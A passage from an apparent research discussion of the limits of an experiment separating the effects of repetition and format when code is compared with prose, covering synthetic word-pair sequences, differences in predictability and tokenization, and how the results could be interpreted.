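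Alternatively, researchers could generate sequences from word pairs found in code and in prose, setting frequency and reliability in advance, as Aoyama and colleagues did with web text. This would give much closer control over repetition. But the sequences would not contain nested blocks or whole sentences, so "format" would mean little more than which tokens tend to follow each other.

An experiment that compares code with another format can't match their predictability perfectly. Code has brackets, keywords and indentation that are easy to guess from the previous few tokens, and text without them would hardly be code. The same number of tokens would also hold different amounts of content, because the tokenizer splits the two formats differently.

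These gaps limit what the result could show. If repetition had a large effect and format had almost none, with a narrow interval around zero, researchers could reasonably conclude that code affects the onset mainly through repetition. Any remaining effect of format would be much harder to interpret, because it could come from nesting, vocabulary, predictability or a kind of repetition that the researchers had failed to match.
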